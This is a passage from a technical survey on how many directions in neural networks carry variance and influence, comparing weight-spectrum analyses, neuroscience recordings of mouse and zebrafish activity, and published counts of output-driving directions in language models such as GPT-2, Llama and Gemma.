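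The untrained network is the best baseline for the Jacobian because it has the same depth, skip connections and widths, but it is an imperfect baseline for counts based on the KL divergence. If ten tokens share all the probability on a prompt, the Fisher matrix has a rank of nine, so G has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues whatever the hidden layers do. An untrained model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary and has no such limit. A trained model could therefore have a much lower local count just because it concentrates probability on a few tokens. Reporting the spectrum of JᵀJ for both models, without the probability weights, would show how much of the difference comes from the layers.

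### How training changes the spectrum

Training starts from random weights, so the singular values that leave the random bulk are a natural place to look for what a network has learned. Each step of gradient descent adds a few rank-one matrices to a layer's weights, roughly one per training example. Their combined effect does not show in the top singular value until it is strong enough to push an outlier past the edge of the bulk. The threshold of Baik and colleagues does not apply directly, because it assumes that signal and noise are independent, but every update depends on the initial random weights. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) derives a condition that allows for this dependence and predicts when each outlier escapes.

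A fixed bulk with a few outliers describes some networks well. In image classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Lauditi and colleagues saw a handful of singular values leave an otherwise unchanged bulk, at similar times in networks of width 256 and 2,048. But when they trained small GPT-style language models on four billion tokens, the whole bulk changed shape. They suggest this happens because language models have so many outputs. These models choose among about 50,000 tokens, far more than their width, so the updates can point in as many directions as the layer has. This explanation is still tentative, because their model of the effect is a linear network after a single training step. Whatever the cause, the change in the bulk means that the number of outliers in a language model's weights can't be assumed to equal the number of directions it has learned.

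### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

Many trained weight matrices have no clear edge. The largest eigenvalues of WᵀW thin out gradually, with a density roughly proportional to λ^−α, so the count depends heavily on the cutoff. The number of eigenvalues above a cutoff t is proportional to t^(1−α), which means that halving t doubles the count when α is 2 and quadruples it when α is 3.

Some researchers believe that α also measures how well a layer has learned. They interpret values above about 6 as a sign of an undertrained layer, values from 2 to 6 as a sign of a good one, and values below 2 as a sign of overfitting. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) argue that the components that generalise concentrate in the tail and that 2 is a critical value. In a controlled example, Prakash and Martin trained a small image classifier far longer than usual. Its average α was 4.0 when it had only memorised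 the training data, 2.9 when it generalised best, and 1.1 after its test accuracy had collapsed. They found α hard to estimate reliably in a second model, a small transformer trained on modular addition.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) provide the best theoretical support in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. They derive a score from the final layer's weights alone. When its one free parameter is set optimally, the score depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. It tracks test accuracy in image models and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. However, the derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, which large language models generally do not.

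The strongest evidence against the diagnostic comes from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist's *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026). They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights or to new random ones. Resetting some of the middle layers barely affected accuracy but often moved α far outside the good range. Other networks lost most of their accuracy while the altered layer kept an α of around 5. Some untrained layers also had an α between 2 and 6 by chance.

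A bad α could be accurate for a layer the network can do without, since such a layer may not have learned much. An α of 5 in a broken network is a borderline case, because Prakash and Martin place the boundary with random-like layers loosely at 5 to 6. But Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks with the singular values held fixed, some at an α of 10 or more, and conclude that networks can generalise well with almost any average α. Among models trained in the usual way, α probably correlates with quality without causing it.

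Two further problems affect comparisons between layers. Hu, Goel and colleagues found in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) that the shape of a matrix alone biases the estimated tail, and they correct for this by sampling submatrices of a fixed shape. Heavy tails may also have several causes. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues derive them from the random noise in gradient descent in *From SGD to Spectra* (2025), and Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney compare a range of other mechanisms in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025). α describes only one weight matrix, so it does not count influential directions, which depend on all the later layers together.

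### Small and random-looking singular values

Outlier counts and tail exponents measure only the top of the spectrum, but the bottom can matter too. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama 8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Several of the feedforward matrices had outliers below the lower edge as well as above the upper one, and the singular vectors of both groups were unusually well aligned with the main directions of the activations. Low outliers are possible because these matrices are not square. With a fourfold expansion, random singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times a common scale, so outliers can fall below that range, whereas the singular values of a square random matrix already reach down to zero.

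Staats and colleagues then deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time. In Pythia's feedforward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth damaged predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle. The effect was more striking in BERT models fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no clear difference to final accuracy, but deleting it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. Staats and colleagues suggest that compressing a model after alignment training could erase the alignment in the same way. This is plausible, but they did not test it on a safety-trained model.

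Even weights that match the random baseline exactly can be essential. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the total was gone. The ordinary network still scored 50%, while the frozen one fell to random guessing because its later layers had learned to rely on the details of the frozen layers' output.

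## What have neuroscientists learned about dimension and influence in large recordings?

Neuroscientists also count the dimensions of activity in large networks, so their results are a useful comparison for language models. They treat each recorded neuron as an axis, so the activity of n neurons at one moment is a point in n-dimensional space. From the early 2000s, they found that a few directions accounted for most of the activity in recordings of dozens to hundreds of neurons, as Perich (2026) recounts in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?* Recordings now contain up to a million neurons, and researchers disagree about whether the dimension keeps rising as they record more neurons.

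### A power law in mouse visual cortex

Stringer and colleagues (2019) challenged the low-dimensional picture in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake mice while showing them about 2,800 natural images twice each. The variance along the nth principal component of the responses followed a power law, falling as 1/n.

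A neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image, and ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) would mix this noise with the response to the image. Stringer and colleagues therefore used cross-validated PCA, which counts only the variation that recurs when the same image is shown twice.

They also proposed a reason for the slope of 1. A population can carry the most information when its spectrum is flat, because no neuron then duplicates another. But they argued that if the spectrum falls more slowly than 1/n, nearly identical images will produce very different activity. On this theory, a slope of 1 gives the highest-dimensional code that is still smooth. The slope persisted after the researchers removed the images' own power-law spectrum, so it did not simply come from the images.

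A power law has no natural cutoff, so the number of dimensions depends heavily on how they are counted. With 10,000 neurons, a 1/n spectrum has a participation ratio of about 58, but nearly 900 directions are needed to reach 75% of the variance. If the same law held for a million neurons, the two counts would be about 126 and 27,000. With a slope above 1, both counts would eventually level off as neurons were added, because the total variance would approach a finite limit.

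The exact slope therefore matters, and Pospisil and Pillow (2024) argue in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that cross-validated PCA gets it wrong. The method measures the signal correctly along each direction, but noise influences which directions it chooses. Suppose two neurons carry a signal with variance 10 along x₁ and none along x₂, and much stronger noise lies along the diagonal between these axes. The method picks the diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it. Each contains half of the signal's variance, so a one-dimensional signal looks like two equal dimensions. In simulations matched to the mouse data, the method consistently made the slope too shallow.

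Pospisil and Pillow estimate the spectrum without choosing directions. They compute unbiased estimates of the average of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, then fit a spectrum to those averages. On the seven original recordings, this gave a slope of about 0.5 for the first ten directions and about 1.2 for the rest. Under this spectrum, 75% of the variance takes 357 directions, compared with 902 under a 1/n law, but the participation ratio is 1.68 times as high. The ratio is higher because it is most sensitive to the largest eigenvalues, and these are more even under the new spectrum, although the first ten directions hold about 30% of the variance in both cases.

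The version of the reanalysis that PNAS published in 2025 concludes that the representation is "substantially lower-dimensional" than the earlier work suggested. This is true of the 75% count but not of the participation ratio. If the slopes were exactly 0.5 and 1.2 and the tail continued indefinitely, the 75% count would level off at about 2,700 however many neurons researchers recorded. But the reanalysis covers only mouse V1. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law extending over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and finds that people share many of the weaker dimensions.

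### From ten thousand neurons to a million

Stringer's mice were looking at images, and the analysis kept only the repeatable response. Manley, Demas and colleagues measured all the activity in spontaneously behaving mice, imaging a million neurons across the cortex, for *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024). They found that the dimension of the activity kept growing with the number of neurons. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half of the variance. The other dimensions had no immediate link to behaviour, and their activity patterns were fine-grained and spread across the cortex.

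Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*. They imaged the whole brains of six larval zebrafish during hunting or spontaneous behaviour, and tracked about 2,000 small regions in each fish. Most of these regions probably contained several neurons. The participation ratio rose and then levelled off as they included more randomly chosen regions.

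The participation ratio can be written in terms of pairs of neurons, which shows why it levels off. The sum of the eigenvalues is the sum of the neurons' variances, and the sum of their squares is the sum of all the squared entries of the covariance matrix. With N neurons there are N variances but about N² covariances, so the covariances eventually dominate, and the ratio approaches

(average variance)² / (average squared covariance between different neurons).

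For example, suppose that every neuron has variance 1 and that the average squared covariance between pairs of neurons is 0.01, which corresponds to typical correlations of about 0.1. The participation ratio is then 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000, and it stays below 100 however many neurons are recorded. Even weak correlations can therefore limit the participation ratio, provided that they do not get weaker as more neurons are recorded.

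Wang and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Manley comes partly from the estimator. Manley and colleagues used shared variance component analysis, which divides the neurons into two groups and finds patterns that both reliably share. It can count very weak dimensions, which the participation ratio nearly ignores. Both findings could be true of the same data. If sixteen directions account for half of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 64, no matter how many weak directions account for the other half.

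| Study | Recording | Estimator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer and colleagues | About 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Cross-validated PCA | Slope of about 1 |
| Pospisil and Pillow | The same | Spectrum fitted to averages of eigenvalue powers | Slope of 0.5 for ten directions, then 1.2 |
| Manley and colleagues | A million neurons across mouse cortex | Shared variance component analysis | Dimension keeps growing |
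| Wang and colleagues | About 2,000 regions in each zebrafish brain | PCA | Slope of 0.47; participation ratio levels off |

The slope of 0.47 describes only part of the zebrafish spectrum. If it held throughout, the participation ratio would keep rising. Wang and colleagues also found that when they divided each eigenvalue's rank by the number of regions sampled, the spectrum of a random sample had nearly the same shape as the spectrum of all the regions. They saw the same pattern in recordings of mice.

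The measured dimension also depends on which neurons are recorded. A random sample from the whole brain soon includes most kinds of activity. But a microscope often records every neuron in one area, where neighbours tend to have similar activity. Widening the area adds new kinds of activity, so the dimension can seem to grow without limit.

Random-network models also disagree about how dimension grows with the number of neurons. In a standard model that balances excitation and inhibition, the average squared covariance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the participation ratio has no upper limit. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates from recordings with a recurrent-network theory and finds that dimension grows more slowly than the number of neurons, assuming that the covariance statistics stay constant. Wang and colleagues tested a randomly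 connected recurrent network and found that its spectrum, unlike the zebrafish one, shifted when they sampled fewer neurons. They reproduced the data with a model in which neurons are placed at random in an abstract space and their correlation falls slowly with distance.

### Curved manifolds

The estimates so far count linear dimensions, the number of perpendicular directions the activity spans. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the activity, and it can be much smaller. For example, ten neurons might track which way an animal is facing, with each neuron firing only for its own tenth of the compass. The heading determines which neuron fires, so one coordinate is enough to specify the state. But each neuron has its own perpendicular axis, so the states span ten linear dimensions.

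In real populations, neurons respond to overlapping ranges, and the activity traces a smooth closed curve that bends through many dimensions. In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) calculated that if each neuron's response to a circular variable is a bell curve whose width is a fraction σ of the circle, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 0.44/σ dimensions. That is four or five dimensions when σ is 0.1 and 44 when σ is 0.01.

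The upper limit on linear dimension grows exponentially with the number of variables driving the activity. For eight variables and broad tuning, it is above 600,000. A small recording cannot reveal this limit, because the linear dimension rises with the number of neurons until it reaches the limit. In a million-neuron recording, the linear dimension could therefore grow almost without interruption even if only eight variables drove the activity. Both sides of the dispute would then be right, one about the number of variables and the other about the linear dimension.

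Perich gives an example from grid cells, neurons that help rats track their location. Their activity spans about six linear dimensions of a space with more than 100, but it lies on the surface of a torus, or doughnut shape, and that surface has only two intrinsic dimensions.

Curvature doesn't explain everything. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) estimate the dimension within small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. They first tested the method on artificial networks of 256 units, trained to respond immediately in the direction of a stimulus. The direction and the time since the trial began should be enough to describe this activity, and the method estimated 2.35 dimensions. Counting the principal components that exceeded those of shuffled data gave 7, while the participation ratio was sometimes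 close to 1 because one component dominated. When they applied the method to Stringer's recordings, the estimated intrinsic dimension was still high, so the responses of mouse V1 to natural images seem to have both a high linear dimension and a high intrinsic one.

### Communication subspaces

All these counts describe how activity varies, which need not match how it affects the rest of the brain. Semedo and colleagues (2019) came closer to influence by looking for the part of V1's activity that predicts activity in V2, the next visual area. They call it a communication subspace. The usual method is reduced-rank regression, which *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* sets out in detail:

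1. Subtract the average response to each stimulus, so that only the fluctuations from trial to trial remain.
2. Fit a matrix of weights, B, that predicts each target neuron as a weighted sum of the source neurons.
3. Find the principal components of the predicted target activity and keep only the first m.
4. Increase m until predictions on new data stop improving. The smallest m that predicts about as well as the full matrix is the dimension of the subspace.

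For example, suppose the source neurons are the three coordinates with variances of 100, 1 and 1, and two target neurons have activity 5x₃ and −2x₃. The fitted weights for the second target are a multiple of those for the first, so a single dimension, x₃, predicts both, even though x₁ has 100 times the variance.

This is closely related to the count that combines variance with influence. The components in step 3 are eigenvectors of BᵀCB, where C is the covariance of the source activity. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as C^½BBᵀC^½, which is the combined matrix C^½MC^½ with the regression weights in place of the Jacobian.

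Predicting V2 from V1 takes fewer dimensions than predicting one group of V1 neurons from another. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* analyses recordings of 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons from anaesthetised monkeys. A fair comparison needs target groups of the same size, so the researchers drew two random groups of 37 neurons from V1, compared one with V2 and compared the two with each other. The lower dimension between areas means that V1 neurons share patterns of fluctuation that have no linear effect on the V2 neurons in the recording.

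Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for the lower dimension between areas in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*. Their model connects V1 and V2 in both directions, and in each area the activity of neighbouring neurons scales down each neuron's response. This process, called divisive normalisation, suppresses weakly driven neurons the most, so they contribute little to the covariance between areas and fewer dimensions remain. The model reproduces the lower dimension without being fitted to those recordings, and removing normalisation raises the dimension. The model also predicts that stronger feedback from V2 to V1 will improve prediction between the areas without changing the number of dimensions, which experimenters could test.

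However, reduced-rank regression measures correlation. If a third area drives both V1 and V2, V1 activity will predict V2 activity even along directions that have no effect on V2. The method can also miss weak dimensions when data are scarce. A full matrix between two groups of 37 neurons has 1,369 weights, while a matrix of rank 2 has only 144 free parameters. With few trials, the rank-2 matrix may therefore predict new data better even if the true connection has more dimensions.

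An area may also have more than one communication subspace. *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity patterns* used timing to separate the two directions of signalling between V1 and V2. Signals from V1 reached V2 after 2–3 milliseconds and involved different patterns of activity from the signals coming back.

### Quiet directions that drive decisions

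Changing neural activity along the directions that best encode a decision can be a poor way to change the decision. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) show this in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*. They recorded from mice that heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. They then fitted a recurrent network to the average activity of 7,884 neurons in a motor area of the cortex, with one unit for each neuron.

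Three coding dimensions separated the trials by tone, upcoming choice and response. Together they accounted for about 20% of the variance in the recordings. To reproduce the data well, the network also needed about seven residual dimensions, perpendicular to the first three. The residual dimensions carried little information about the choice, and adding them raised the variance explained only from about 90% to 97%.

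The researchers then pushed the network's activity during the delay. A push along the choice dimension usually faded and left the decision unchanged, although it had more effect late in the delay. Pushes along a few of the residual dimensions reliably switched the decision, even though each of these held only 1–4% of the variance. Pushes of similar size outside all ten dimensions had no effect. Perturbing the 20–30 neurons most aligned with an influential residual dimension also switched the choice, while perturbing the most choice-selective neurons did not. Yet the firing of the neurons aligned with the residual dimension differed between left and right trials by only 0.3 spikes per second, compared with 15 for the choice-selective neurons.

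This happens because the network amplifies some residual activity and passes it into the choice dimension. Let y be the choice signal and z a residual one, and suppose that at each step the new y is 0.9y + 2z and the new z is 0.5z. If we add 1 to y, the change in y shrinks to 0.9, then 0.81. If we add 1 to z instead, the change in y grows to 2, then 2.8, then about 3 before it starts to shrink. In the fitted network, a push to the residual activity can move the activity far enough that it settles on the other choice.

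A monitor that read only y at the moment of the push would miss the change in z. An influence matrix computed from the immediate effect on y would miss it too, but one computed over several later steps would not. The same problem arises in language models when a direction affects only later tokens.

The researchers made these perturbations in the fitted network, not in mice. Different networks can reproduce the same average activity but respond differently to perturbations, so the result depends on the fit. It held for different random starting points, for both hemispheres and for networks with 9 to 13 dimensions. The researchers also say it agrees with earlier experiments that stimulated neurons in living mice. The result is good evidence that small variance and weak selectivity do not make a direction safe to ignore, but weaker evidence about which directions control a mouse's decisions.

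### What carries over to language models

Many of the difficulties in this dispute come from the limits of brain recording. Neuroscientists record only a sample of neurons and have to separate signal from noise across repeats. In a language model, researchers can read every coordinate of the residual stream, and the same text produces essentially the same state each time.

Interventions on language models are also far more precise. Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, used light to stimulate between 1 and 16 chosen neurons in mouse visual cortex while imaging hundreds of their neighbours. That is very precise for a brain, but a researcher can change a language model's activations in any direction by any amount and compute the Jacobian exactly, so they don't need to infer influence from a regression.

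The measured dimension still depends on the inputs. Perich notes that activity in the motor cortex seems to have more dimensions when researchers sample a broad range of movements than when animals only reach from point to point, as in many early experiments. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* that, as more neurons were included, dimension in the sensory cortex of alert rats grew faster between trials than while the rats responded to a stimulus. A language model's measured dimension could likewise be low because the prompts were few or similar, even if the researchers recorded every unit perfectly.

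Curvature matters for monitoring because most probes are linear. If a model stored a variable on a ring, like the heading in the ten-neuron example, a nonlinear readout could summarise it with one number, but linear probes would need several directions to follow it around the whole ring. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore not enough to make linear monitoring easy.

Results from recording more neurons are also a poor guide to what happens as models get larger. A larger recording shows more of the same brain, but a wider language model is a different network, trained separately.

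## How many directions drive the output of a trained language model?

On a single input, a few directions account for most of the influence on the next token. Published counts for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters range from about 3 to 50, out of roughly 4,000 dimensions. Across many inputs, the influential directions may span most of the model's dimensions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The two answers differ mostly because researchers measured different things.

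### Counts for a single input

*FishBack* reports the most detailed local counts. It computes the exact matrix G (the KL-weighted influence matrix for one input) for GPT-2 small in 100 contexts per layer. The median effective rank was 18 at layer 3, 29 at layer 6, 117 at layer 9 and 131 at layer 11, out of 768 dimensions. Participation ratios from the same spectra range only from about 6 to 34.

Random matrix theory would predict some of the rise with depth, because a change at layer 3 passes through more layers than a change at layer 11. An untrained copy of GPT-2 might therefore show some of the same trend.

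Calculating the exact matrix for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B required too much computation, so the researchers kept only the 50 strongest directions and the thousand or so most probable tokens. The median effective rank was between 4.2 and 5.6 at three layers of Llama and between 3.2 and 6.1 at three layers of Qwen. The effective rank also varied between contexts. At layer 16 of Llama, it was between 2.9 and 11.2 for the middle half of the contexts.

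Dropping the other directions could make these counts too low. At layer 16 of Llama, the largest of the 50 eigenvalues is typically about 4,000 times the smallest. If each of the 4,046 discarded directions were as influential as the weakest one kept, together they would have about as much influence as the strongest direction, and the effective rank could rise from about 6 to several dozen or more. The discarded eigenvalues are probably smaller than that, since the eigenvalues in GPT-2 small fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred. Even so, "about 5" is best treated as a count within the top 50 directions. Shafran and Geva's median of 23 to 47 directions, for models of similar size, is also a local count.

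Mudarisov and colleagues tested directly whether the leading directions matter more than the rest. They used ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models. At each layer, they found the leading eigenvectors of G and pushed the state by the same distance either within the span of those eigenvectors or perpendicular to it. Pushes within the span changed the output probabilities by orders of magnitude more than perpendicular pushes at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the last layers. The participation ratio also rose with depth, as in GPT-2 small, but stayed far below the width. The paper plots both results but does not state the values.

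Their matrix covers changes to the states of all the tokens in the text at once. For a 512-token text and a width of 4,096, that is about 2.1 million dimensions. The rank still can't exceed 4,096, because every effect on the prediction passes through the last token's final state. *Prompt Geometry* derives the same limit for changes to a prompt's token embeddings.

The inside pushes predictably had more effect, since the researchers chose those directions for their influence. The size of the gap is more informative, but it compares typical directions rather than total influence. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, a random push within the top ten directions would have about 990 times the effect of a push of equal size outside them, yet the outside directions together hold 9% of the total influence.

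*Prompt Geometry* provides evidence that this kind of curvature also predicts the effect of ordinary changes to a prompt. The study used 200 messages written to a fictional bank's chatbot, with 50 single-token edits to each. For Qwen3-0.6B, it measured the distance between the original and edited prompts by adding up the KL curvature along the straight path between their embeddings. This distance had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the change in the model's prediction, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary distance between embeddings. The study did not count how many directions drive the output.

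### A pooled estimate from autoencoder features

Sarkar and Deka tried to estimate the pooled number. They applied seven sparse autoencoders, with 16,384 to 1,048,576 features each, to layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. They gave each feature an attribution score for its effect on the output, using 200 passages of generic text. They set a score threshold that 2% of the smallest autoencoder's features passed, and used the same threshold for the larger ones.

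As the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of active features (those active on more than one token in 10,000) rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number of features above the attribution threshold rose only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427 (resampling the features gave a 95% interval of 3.86 to 4.91 for the growth factor). Larger dictionaries therefore mostly added features that respond to the text but have little effect on the output. In a separate comparison, the number of influential features grew more slowly than dictionary size in all three autoencoder designs tested.

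To turn the feature counts into a number of dimensions, they fitted the curve

N(m) = κ(1 − e^(−m/τ)),

where m is the dictionary size, κ is the level at which the count flattens out, and τ sets how quickly it gets there. They fitted only the four largest dictionaries, because the count first fell and then rose. The best fit had κ ≈ 1,990 and τ ≈ 881,000.

| Features in the dictionary | Features above the threshold | Fitted curve |
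|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 37 |
| 32,768 | 240 | 73 |
| 65,536 | 171 | 143 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 512 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 893 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 |

The counts had not levelled off, since the last doubling of the dictionary raised the count by 87%. The plateau is therefore extrapolated from the shape of the chosen curve. The fit is also very uncertain because it estimates two parameters from four points. One standard method gives a 95% interval of 0 to 4,225 for κ, and resampling gives 545 to 5,130. Both intervals extend beyond the 2,304 dimensions available.

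The ratio of κ to the width is exactly as uncertain as κ, because the width is a constant. Sarkar and Deka argue that the ratio is more robust because two different curves gave ratios of 0.86 and 0.77, but the resampling interval for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.2.

They attribute the early dip to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one influential feature into two that each fall below the threshold. They could test this only indirectly because they had not saved the decoder directions.

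They also report a participation ratio of about 280, which stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. They computed it from the features' attribution scores, not from the eigenvalues of the influence matrix, so it means that influence is concentrated in roughly 280 features. Those features may overlap, so the true number of dimensions need not lie between 280 and 1,990.

### Checks on the pooled estimate

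Sarkar and Deka decided before running one of their checks that it would pass if the number of influential features grew less than tenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest for at least four of five thresholds. The check failed because only three thresholds met this condition.

| Threshold, relative to the original | Growth in influential features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 12.3-fold |
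| 1 | 4.35-fold |
| 3 | 3.1-fold |
| 10 | 4.4-fold |

At the loosest threshold, the influential features grew faster than the active ones, which reverses the main result. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to noise, which they say they can't separate from signal at such low scores. An appendix describes another sweep, which covered thresholds from a quarter of the original to four times it and found growth of only 4.0- to 4.7-fold throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth at 0.3, which is within the range of thresholds in that sweep.

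The second check was the 64-dimensional toy model in which their autoencoders recovered none of the 50 influential directions. A true direction counted as recovered if a learned direction had a high enough cosine similarity with it. Recovering none, even with a cutoff of 0.3, is worse than expected by chance. In 64 dimensions, a random direction passes this cutoff for a given true direction about once in 130 tries, so a few hundred random directions should match most of the 50. The test itself may have been faulty, unless it considered only a few features from each autoencoder, but either way the result does not support the method.

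The third check was more successful, but its results depended heavily on the prompts. Earlier researchers had identified 56 features that a small model, Pythia-70m, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. When Sarkar and Deka ranked features on prompts about agreement, the top 1% included 24 of the 56, the top 2% included 43 and the top 5% included 55. With generic text, they recovered only 4%. They interpret the generic count as an upper bound on the combined features of many tasks. But a list covering those tasks should contain most of the agreement features, and the generic list missed nearly all of them.

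The sample was also small. If each of the 200 passages contributed a single gradient, the gradients would span at most 200 dimensions, far fewer than 1,990. The study is reasonable evidence that, above a fairly strict threshold, the number of influential features grows more slowly than the number of active ones, but it is very weak evidence for any particular number of dimensions.

### Attention outputs

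Besides its feedforward block, each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens and adds the result to the residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, found that attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions than feedforward outputs or the residual stream itself. Across Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models, about 60% of the directions held 99% of the variance in attention outputs, compared with more than 90% of the directions for feedforward outputs and the residual stream.

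The subspace is "low-dimensional" only relative to the model's width, since 60% of 4,096 is still about 2,460 directions. The researchers traced the effect mainly to the output projection, the matrix that maps the combined results of the attention heads into the residual stream. This matrix shrinks some directions much more than others, leaving almost no variance along the ones it shrinks most.

They also tested how many of these directions Llama-3.1-8B needs by keeping only the highest-variance components of one kind of activation. To recover 99% of the performance lost by deleting that activation entirely, they had to keep 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for feedforward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. At a width of 4,096, these are about 1,600, 3,900 and 3,970 directions.

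Wang and colleagues' result supports the claim that a model uses most of its width over varied text better than Sarkar and Deka's fit does. It probably overstates the number of components required, because they ranked components by variance, and ranking by influence might require fewer.

The low dimension of attention outputs also affects how many autoencoder features become active. Features usually start as random directions, many of which lie largely outside the space that attention outputs occupy. In an autoencoder with a million features, 87% never became active. Wang and colleagues reduced this to below 1% by starting the features inside the occupied subspace and changing the optimiser. The number of active features therefore depends on how researchers train the autoencoder as well as on the language model.

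### Outlier coordinates

A few very large values can make a model's states look almost one-dimensional. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found such values when they recorded the states of individual words in a range of language models. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest values reached about 8,000, and one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values were only 30 to 40, and it took hundreds of components to explain as much of the variance.

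For example, suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates. All but one vary independently with a variance of 1. The remaining coordinate is zero on 999 tokens out of 1,000 and 8,000 on the other. Its variance is 0.001 × 0.999 × 8,000², or about 64,000, while the other 4,095 coordinates have a total variance of 4,095. The outlier coordinate therefore holds 94% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.13. If we leave out the tokens where the outlier coordinate is 8,000, the ratio rises to 4,095.

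These values tend to appear on particular tokens, especially the marker that many models place at the start of a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies them as the main cause of the apparent compression in middle layers. Their position may also explain part of the difference between Qwen and Llama. Llama's tokenizer adds a start marker before the first word, but Qwen's does not, so in Qwen these values may fall on an ordinary word that Li and Subramani recorded.

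The other dimensions still carry information. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the states look nearly one-dimensional, a linear probe identified the grammatical form of a word, such as plural or past tense, with 96% accuracy. The accuracy for Llama-3-8B was 97%. Researchers can avoid underestimating the dimension by removing extreme states before measuring it. Wang and colleagues, for instance, dropped states whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean.

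### Reconciling the published counts

The table shows how the main counts differ in definition. The number after each model is its width.

| Source and model | Quantity | Layer | Prompts | Local or pooled | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FishBack*, GPT-2 small (768) | Effective rank of G | 3 to 11 | 100 contexts per layer | Local | None | 18 to 131 |
| *FishBack*, GPT-2 small (768) | Participation ratio of G | 3 to 11 | The same | Local | None | About 6 to 34 |
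| *FishBack*, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B (4,096) | Effective rank of G | 6 to 27 | Contexts for testing verb forms | Local | Top 50 directions | 3 to 6 |
| Mudarisov and colleagues, ten models | Participation ratio of G over all tokens | Throughout | Web text and Wikipedia | Local, though an appendix describes averaging | None | Far below the width |
| Sarkar and Deka, Gemma 2 2B (2,304) | Plateau of a curve fitted to feature counts | 12 | 200 generic passages | Pooled | Top 2% of the smallest dictionary | 1,990 (545 to 5,130) |
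| Sarkar and Deka, Gemma 2 2B (2,304) | Participation ratio of feature scores | 12 | The same | Pooled | None | About 280 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B (4,096) | Principal components of the residual stream needed for prediction | Intermediate | 10 million tokens | Pooled | 99% of the loss recovered | About 3,970 |
| Li and Subramani, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Principal components of the states | Middle | Words in English sentences | Pooled | 50–90% of the variance | 1 or 2 |

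Even within one model, the number of directions depends heavily on the formula and the layer. The *FishBack* counts for GPT-2 small range from about 6 to 131, although they all describe the same kind of matrix. At any one layer, the effective rank is roughly three to four times the participation ratio. Between layers 3 and 11, the effective rank rises about sevenfold.

Thresholds also make layers difficult to compare. In Gemma 2 2B, the attribution score that separates the top 2% of features is 20 times lower at layer 23 than at layer 1. Using the same absolute score at every layer would therefore count many more features in early layers than in late ones. Taking the top 2% at each layer instead would always give 328 features, whatever the model was doing.

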